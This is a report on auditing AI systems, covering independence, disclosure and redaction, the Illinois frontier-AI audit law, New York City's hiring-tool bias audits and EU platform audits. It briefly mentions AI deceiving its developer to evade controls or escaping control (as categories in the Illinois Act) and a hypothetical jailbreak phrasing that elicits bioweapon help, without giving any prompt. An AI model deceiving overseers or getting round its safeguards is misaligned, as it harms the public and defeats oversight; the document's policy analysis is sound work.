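Suppose that 100 of 200 hiring tools are unfair, and that no auditor wrongly accuses a fair one. An independent outsider with little access detects 40 of the unfair tools, so 60 of the 160 tools it clears are unfair, or 38 per cent. A hired auditor with full access detects 90 but, under pressure from clients, reports only 45, so 55 of the 155 tools it clears are unfair, or 35 per cent. If an auditor had full access and reported everything it found, only 10 of the 110 tools it cleared would be unfair, or 9 per cent. These numbers are invented,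 but they illustrate why independence and access each achieve little without the other. Raji and colleagues similarly suspect that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent.

A contract doesn't guarantee good access. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58 per cent of hired auditors said they lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50 per cent of auditors with no contract. The groups had only 16 and 11 people respectively, so the difference means little.

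A combined design would prevent the company from choosing the auditor or the questions but preserve the auditor's access. For the recruitment firm, complaints from rejected applicants could trigger the audit. A public body would assign a vetted auditor, who would agree on the questions with some of those applicants and then examine the firm's log under supervision. The firm could correct factual errors but not veto the findings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) also describes researchers and civil society as vital to auditing in the EU, so vetting should not be limited to universities and large audit firms.

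Article 40(4) already has several of these features, since researchers propose the questions and a regulator can compel the company to answer. Its record up to September 2026 is a good reason to also keep unofficial audits legal. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need a regulator's approval to test three programs, and IBM released a new version within ten weeks of hearing from them.

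## What must be disclosed, to whom, and what may be withheld

Buolamwini and Gebru could publish everything they found because they had not promised the companies confidentiality. Auditors usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see a company's logs or a model's weights, so whether anyone else learns their findings depends on who has a duty to disclose them.

### Who owes what to whom

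Some duties to disclose come from law, some from contracts, and others from ethical argument alone. The recruitment firm's audit could involve all three.

| Who should tell | Whom | What | Basis of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor | The firm's board | All the findings, with the evidence | Contract |
| The firm | Employers who buy its services | The auditor's conclusion and its limits | Contract, if the employers ask for it |
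| The firm | Rejected applicants | That a program ranked them, and roughly how | Law in some places, otherwise ethical argument |
| The firm | A regulator | The audit report | Law, but only for some companies |
| The auditor | A regulator | A serious danger that the firm is hiding | Usually ethical argument alone |
| The regulator | The public | What it has learned from the reports it receives | Law, where one exists |

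A contract mostly protects the people who signed it. An employer can refuse to buy from a firm until it sees the audit report, but an applicant has nothing to bargain with. Laws can protect people in that position, though each covers only some companies. New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias audits, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish audit reports, but neither law covers a letting agency.

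Where no law applies, there is still a case for telling an applicant what the program counted against her, because the ranking can keep her from getting a job and she can't contest a mistake without that information. Applicants who know about the penalty for gaps might disguise them, which is a fair reason for the firm to keep the exact points private. But a parent who knows that the penalty exists can explain the gap, which gives the firm better information.

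### The Illinois law

Illinois has the first US law that requires the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the state's House and 52 to 5 in its Senate. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill. The Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

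The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

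An auditor under the Act therefore tests one ethical principle, the avoidance of harm, and only in extreme cases, so a developer could pass the audit with a model that ranks women's CVs unfairly.

Each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer handles these risks. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them unless the developer's framework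 repeats them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's requirements in general, which is broader than the Act's text.

Because the developer writes the framework, much of the audit checks the company against its own rules, as happened at AstraZeneca. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, but it doesn't set those thresholds.

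The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The auditor and the audited company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

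The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records can undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. An auditor with no notes would also struggle to defend a conclusion two years later.

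Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials don't routinely see the full report, and even if they ask for access, the Act lets the developer redact it. Cooley, a law firm, says that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the state, which could give the mistaken impression that officials see the whole document.

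Another provision exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. But the audit provisions don't entitle officials to any. This gap is odd, because the same Act sets up a confidential channel for developers to send the state summaries of their internal risks, and the full audit report could go through that channel too.

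A developer may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as publishing a report that doesn't comply, and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer that barely qualifies, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

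### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act served as models for the Illinois law. The table compares their main disclosure duties with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The entries for the two states follow Latham & Watkins.

| | Illinois | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
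| Applies from | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| To the public | Framework, report on each new model, audit summary and redacted audit report | Framework, report on each new model | Framework, report on each new model | Summary of the training content |
| Incidents, to the authorities | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
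| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws in practice set a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That is plausible for the published frameworks, but only Illinois requires the audit.

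California and New York require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could comply by describing a modest arrangement. It would then have to do what it described, but no outsider would routinely check whether it had.

None of the three state laws gives rejected applicants rights comparable to those in the EU AI Act. The Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk, and employers must tell applicants when they use such a tool to help make decisions about them. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The duty to inform applicants was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

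The AI Act requires high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to pass a "conformity assessment" before sale, but the company that makes a hiring tool normally carries out the assessment itself. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors, but this reading is too hopeful for hiring tools.

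### What an audit report should contain

A reader needs enough information to judge how far to rely on a conclusion. For the recruitment firm, that might take only a page.

| Part of the report | What the recruitment firm's report might state |
|---|---|
| Scope | The ranking program's treatment of men and women, for all 10,000 applicants last year |
| Exclusions | Disability, because the firm holds no data on it, and the interviews that followed shortlisting |
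| Access refused | Managers' emails about the launch, which the firm withheld on legal advice |
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The firm did both. The fee was $40,000 whatever the result. |
| Methods | The auditor recalculated the ratio from the raw log and checked the log against 200 applicants' emails |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable, for the ratio only |
| Conclusion | The ratio was 0.70, below the required 0.80, so the firm did not meet the criterion |
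| The firm's response | It accepts the finding and will remove the penalty for gaps by 1 June |

ISED, Canada's innovation and industry department, recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The recruitment firm's ratio has an interval of about 0.65 to 0.75, which is entirely below 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure.

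The firm's response should appear under the firm's name, separate from the findings. If the firm negotiates changes to the auditor's wording instead, readers can't tell which sentences the auditor would have written alone.

The Illinois Act requires the report to describe the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and to list the people who did the work. The Act doesn't require the auditor to state the fee, the level of assurance or what the developer refused to show, but an auditor can include these to make the report easier to understand.

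*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this kind of context. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, and what access and resources they had. It also covers the integrity of the process, including how the auditors were chosen and paid and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All of this can go in an existing report instead of a separate document.

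The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclosed. Each item scored 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account. Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators such as METR, and all seven scored 0 for integrity. No report described what would make its findings obsolete.

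These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report that said it had no review, and justified that, would get full marks for that item. The sample is also small and predates the embedded assessments of 2026. Still, the pattern is useful because the neglected items are the ones a reader needs to judge independence. Rules had done little to help. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight asked for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two about access.

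An auditor could also lie on a card by describing extensive access that it never had, and readers would have no way to tell. An inspector could later expose that specific lie, but would have no false statement to expose if the auditor had left out the subject of access.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, clear reporting of methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a forum member that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It discloses whether the developer paid, which versions of the model it could test, and for how long. It also says in its public report if it thinks its access was inadequate. SecureBio writes and publishes its own report where it can, as it did for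 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that a developer can't quote the findings out of context.

AEF-1 and audit cards would require an evaluator to disclose unflattering facts about the evaluation itself. But both are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the terms can look for another evaluator.

### Full publication or redaction

One argument for publishing audit reports in full is that the people who bear the risk never agreed to keep the company's secrets and may need the details to protect themselves or to object. Another is that whoever edits a report has an interest in the result, particularly if the company does the editing. Full publication also lets readers find the auditor's mistakes and compare companies, and an auditor who expects expert readers has a reason to be careful.

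Security is the most persuasive reason to withhold information. If an auditor finds a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, publishing it would let any reader do the same. ISED recommends sharing such methods only with trusted parties who can act on them, like the developer or a government institute, and giving the public a high-level description.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may have been trained on the questions. ISED thinks evaluators may need to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. SecureBio keeps some questions to itself and compares a model's results on those with its results on the rest. A large gap suggests that the model has seen the shared questions.

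These two arguments mostly concern how the auditor ran a test, so they rarely justify hiding the result. An auditor can report that a model gave dangerous help in 11 of 200 attempts without publishing the attempts, and can describe how experts wrote the test questions without releasing them. If the result itself would help an attacker, for example by revealing an unrepaired weakness, it is usually enough to delay publication until the weakness is repaired. The Illinois Act, however, sets no date by which a redaction must end.

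Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same fact can be both a secret and a bad finding. Suppose a developer's new training method works well because it uses customers' private conversations. The developer could correctly call this commercially sensitive, but an ethical audit should reveal it. The auditor could leave out how the method works and still report that the developer used customers' private conversations.

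The legal risks that make companies wary of giving auditors access also make them wary of publishing the results. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. The warning is realistic, but it is a poor reason to redact, because one purpose of an audit is to help regulators find problems. Still, if anything candid that managers write may end up in court, they will write less candidly, and auditors will have less information to review.

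UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a discussion among evaluators that left open what they should share and how flexible report templates should be. Participants thought openness was less of a problem for tests of harmless abilities, which suggests that most audits of tools for hiring staff or letting property need few redactions beyond people's names.

### A weak rule and a strict one

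OpenAI's terms for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in let it redact any non-public information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this power to hide a bad result, but the terms would have allowed it. Under SecureBio's much stricter rule, a developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but may not remove results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

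An invented report on a frontier developer shows the difference, with the Illinois rule in between.

| What the auditor wrote | Any non-public information can go | Illinois | SecureBio's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave dangerous help in 11 of 200 tests | Can go | Should stay, though the developer might cite public safety | Stays |
| The wording of the 11 requests | Can go | Can go | Goes |
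| The system that monitors misuse was off for nine days in March | Can go | The developer might cite cybersecurity | Stays |
| How many chips the developer used for training | Can go | Can go, if it is a trade secret | Goes, with a note that the conclusion doesn't depend on it |

Under the weak rule, a reader who finds nothing alarming in the report learns very little, since the developer could have removed anything alarming. Under the strict rule, the developer may withhold the two items that could do damage if published but must publish the two that the public has a reason to know.

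The Illinois rule is reasonable in principle because it allows only necessary redactions. But the developer decides what is necessary, and the officials who might disagree see the same redacted version as the public. They would have the developer's stated justification, and the attorney general could sue over a bad one. Requiring the auditor to certify that the redactions don't change the conclusions would be an easy improvement and would reveal nothing secret.

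### When the company hides a serious danger

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer's auditor finds that an unusual way of phrasing a request gets the public chatbot to give real help with making a biological weapon. The company thinks the auditor is exaggerating. It plans to deal with the problem in its next model, four months away, and meanwhile redacts the finding, citing public safety. May the auditor warn anyone, given that she has signed a confidentiality agreement?

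An auditor's contract probably allows her to bypass the managers and go to the board. She can also resign or refuse to sign a report she considers misleading. The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor's signature on the report. These steps put pressure on the company but don't reveal the problem to outsiders.

Courts don't always enforce a duty of confidence when lives are at stake. In the English case *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man who had killed five people hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support his transfer out of a secure hospital. Egdell concluded that the man was still dangerous, and the lawyers withdrew the application and did not disclose the report. Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy went to the government. The Court of Appeal held that the public interest justified the disclosure. The trial judge had said that Egdell could not lawfully have sold the story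 to a newspaper. The case shows how a court might distinguish a confidential warning to someone responsible from a public announcement, though an auditor in Illinois couldn't rely on an English decision.

Whistleblower law gives an outside auditor limited protection. The Illinois Act bars developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees", those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but an outside auditor isn't the developer's employee. According to LegiScan, the Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations. That might help a junior auditor whose own firm punished her for speaking up, but it probably wouldn't stop the developer from suing the firm.

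The Act also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state. But most kinds of incident it defines count only if someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. A chatbot that could help someone make a weapon, but hasn't yet, would probably not qualify.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her some protection. Someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is not liable under trade secret law. The developer could still try to sue for breach of contract, and the Act protects her only if she suspects a violation. The blacked-out finding may be one if the developer's framework promised to fix such problems quickly or if the company has told the public that its safeguards work. If the framework never mentioned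 this kind of failure, the problem may be gravely dangerous without violating any rule.

She would be better protected in the EU. The whistleblower directive covers employees, self-employed people and people who work for contractors, and it applies to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects someone who goes to the press if the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. Like the American law, however, it protects only reports of lawbreaking, which leaves out some dangers.

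AI auditors have no professional code with the force of those governing doctors or accountants. The codes of related professions mostly support disclosure to prevent harm. The international code for accountants permits them to tell an authority immediately about an imminent breach of the law that would cause substantial harm to the public, and does not treat this as a breach of confidentiality. The Association for Computing Machinery tells its members to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can themselves cause harm.

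According to the philosopher Richard De George, an employee may blow the whistle when a product threatens serious harm to the public, the employee has told a superior, and internal channels have failed. The employee has a duty to do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will prevent the harm. Many employees have little more than suspicions, so they have no such duty. An auditor will usually meet the last two conditions, because an auditor's job is to gather convincing evidence and an official is likely to take an auditor's warning seriously.

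There are serious objections to a duty to warn, and they favour a narrow one, under which the auditor would tell the company first and then only an authority that can keep the matter confidential. Companies let auditors in because auditors keep secrets. If auditors start reporting their clients, companies will show them less, and future auditors will miss dangers like the one she found. She may also be wrong about the chatbot, in which case she has damaged a company for nothing. These objections don't justify silence, because a company has no legitimate business reason to refuse access to auditors who might report a mass-casualty risk to the government.

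The same phrasing may also work on other companies' chatbots. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) observes that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many, or tell nobody. Unlike the auditor, an authority such as a government institute could quietly test several models and alert each developer. A public warning would be harder to justify here, because people can't do much to protect themselves from somebody else's weapon, and learning that a trick exists would prompt others to look for it. A warning would be easier to justify for a danger that users can avoid, such as a medical chatbot that recommends fatal doses.

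It is simplest to settle all this in the contract, before anyone finds anything. Charnock and colleagues want agreements for embedded assessments to cover legal protections and a safe harbour as well as access, security and independence. The contract could name the authority the auditor may contact, define which dangers qualify and bar the developer from suing over a report made in good faith. SecureBio's published principles protect its right to report unfavourable results but don't cover what SecureBio would do if a developer left a serious danger in place.

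US securities law has gone further since 1995 and made escalation a duty for the auditors of public companies. Adapted to the chatbot, with a catastrophic danger in place of the illegal act that the securities law requires, the procedure would be:

1. The auditor tells the company's management and makes sure that the board knows.
2. If management doesn't take timely and appropriate action, the auditor reports formally to the board.
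3. The board has one business day to inform the regulator and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the regulator, whether or not she also resigns.

The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in such a report. Auditors have rarely had to send one, perhaps because boards that know the regulator will find out within two days have good reason to notify the regulator themselves.

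## Whether required audits have changed behaviour

Michael Power's description of auditing as a ritual that produces comfort is most worrying when the law requires the audit. In *The Audit Society* he argued that auditors can seldom observe the quality their readers care about, so they examine the organisation's controls and paperwork instead. The organisation may then keep its paperwork in order and carry on as before, which Power called decoupling, or staff may shift their work towards whatever the auditor can check, which he called colonisation. Scandals rarely discredit auditing itself, because people blame the individual auditor and ask for more audits.

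If Power is right about AI, required audits should find few faults where a careful second check finds many, as happened with pollution in Gujarat before the reforms. Audited systems should also improve no faster than unaudited ones. He would be wrong if auditors regularly reported faults, companies fixed them, and the people affected fared better than those dealing with similar unaudited companies. But if a law fails because few audits take place or because nobody acts on them, its failure wouldn't show whether auditing works.

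### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. After two delays, it took effect in July 2023. It requires a yearly independent audit of tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for a job or promotion in the city.

The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. The data should come from real use of the tool, though several employers may pool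 theirs. The auditor may use other data, called "test data", only if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the careers section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, each group's numbers, rates and ratios, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

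The law sets no minimum ratio, and it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. One needs an audit because it gives the score a weight of 40 per cent, more than the 30 per cent it gives to both an interview and references. The other doesn't need one because it gives the score 30 per cent and the interview 40 per cent. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights or formally challenge the decision.

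### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for employers' audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

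The students found no audit on the websites of about 95 per cent of the employers, but the study doesn't show that all of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no automated tools, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Because outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers, they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

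The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law evidently changed that company's behaviour, though perhaps not to applicants' benefit, since nobody audits the human recruiters who screen them instead.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios in two areas.

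An employer with a bad audit result may be safer breaking the law than publishing it. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which can cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Those fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

The students searched only a few months after the law took effect, and most of the employers they checked hire Cornell graduates. A later search lasted much longer and covered all kinds of employers, but still found few audits.

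### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue.

These audits had less favourable results than the Cornell sample. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The findings differ partly because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to count it in this group. Still, companies did publish unfavourable numbers, which is evidence against the idea that audits only provide reassurance.

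It is much less clear that the numbers were right. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several this was true of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown race, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

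The sample audit in the city's rules can be used to try this. It includes 41 Native American applicants, of whom the tool selected 18, giving a ratio of 0.85, and 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Native American, the true ratio could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78. The ratio for women, a much larger group, could be anything from 0.81 to 1.17.

In the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28 per cent if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

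The required measure can also miss discrimination when the data are complete. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit ratio is therefore 1.00. But the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men. Women reach the interview at 0.11 times the men's rate, and the employer has complied with the law.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports relied on test data rather than real applicants' records, and in some of these a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so an audit based on them would make almost any tool look fair. When audits used real records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools seemed to share some underlying results.

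The public record of the law's first 16 months isn't enough to determine whether the law reduced bias. Thirteen of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, but the reports didn't make clear whether the tools had changed in the meantime, and some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period.

### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a poor but necessary first attempt.

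The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the records and has no duty to share them. The auditors were also largely free to choose what to test. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets an audit leave out particular periods as long as the report discloses the choice.

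Some of the practices they described broke the rules. Employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which is supposed to be independent. Auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half the people were women, because half the population is. If an auditor applied that assumption to both the applicants and the people selected, every tool would get a ratio of 1.00.

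Other accounts were more encouraging. Some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once the early results suggested a problem. One auditor said the audits had prompted clients to write down how their AI systems worked and to discuss how they should use them. Groves and colleagues heard this from people who sell audits and related advice, so it is weak evidence that companies learned something from the audits.

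The calculation is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do this. Automation could make compliance cheap for a small employer, but the software can't supply missing records or detect whether the employer chose its records honestly.

### Enforcement

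The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that a tool was used and that the employer should have had it audited. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints, and a year after it came out, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found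 at least 17 potential problems in the same companies' audits.

This comparison resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. The 17 problems were only potential breaches, but the department had little basis for its confidence because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

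The department has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Employers have more reason to commission an audit if they expect an investigation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also tells them to expect stronger enforcement, though DCI conducts many of these audits and so benefits if employers take the law more seriously.

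Since January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). They don't require an audit. New York City's law does require some employers to audit for bias, but it leaves it to other laws to ban any discrimination they find. Each law would probably work better if it included both a ban and an audit requirement.

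### Audits of the largest online platforms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act test Power's argument better, because companies can't decide the law doesn't apply to them. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines pass the Act's threshold of 45 million users, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with duties that include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

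The independence rules are also stricter than New York's. Auditors can't accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audit in the year before or after.

The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, but may leave out confidential information.

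Accountancy firms carried out most of the first round of audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and several of Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting. The companies published the reports in late 2024, and negative overall opinions were common. Auditors were willing to tell their own clients that they were breaking the law, which suggests that they did more than provide reassurance. However, a company gets the same overall opinion for failing a minor duty as for neglecting a serious risk, so readers have to look at the conclusion on each duty to see how serious the failures were.

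Researchers have since questioned how deeply the auditors looked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how the auditors checked the platforms' recommendation systems, and argues for testing the algorithms themselves. For example, the Act requires these platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling the user. An auditor could confirm that the setting exists and read the company's description of it, but it would be more convincing to create two accounts with very different histories, turn profiling off in both, and see whether the recommendations still differ.

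*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) concentrates on sampling, which is necessary because no auditor can read everything on a platform. If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen decisions to remove posts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 5 per cent. On a platform that removes a million posts a month, that could mean almost 50,000 mistakes a month.

It is hard to tell whether these audits have changed the platforms. The Commission later fined X, but it had announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. Every platform above the threshold has an audit, so there is no similar group without audits to compare them with. Researchers could compare platforms just above 45 million users with those just below, though the larger ones also have other extra duties.

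### Audit-washing

A company can also use a weak or narrow audit to make a system appear more trustworthy than the evidence allows, which critics call audit-washing. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that such claims are hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse.

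The best-known dispute concerns HireVue, which announced in January 2021 that an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. This was the audit described earlier, which reviewed the documentation for one assessment. HireVue also announced that it had dropped facial analysis, its most criticised feature, a change it attributed to its own research. A casual reader of the announcement might have thought that the auditor had cleared all of HireVue's products or had brought about the change.

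Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. The report's confidentiality terms made it hard to discuss in public. The auditor may have done exactly what it was hired to do, but the announcement implied a broader examination than the auditor had carried out, which was arguably audit-washing.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson and colleagues, describes a different arrangement at Pymetrics, which used computer games to assess job candidates. The company paid researchers at Northeastern University a little over $100,000 through a grant. The payment didn't depend on the result, and the researchers could publish whatever they found. They examined the source code and data to see whether the company's method for removing bias worked as promised, and whether a mistake or deliberate tampering could defeat it. They concluded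 that the process met the four-fifths rule.

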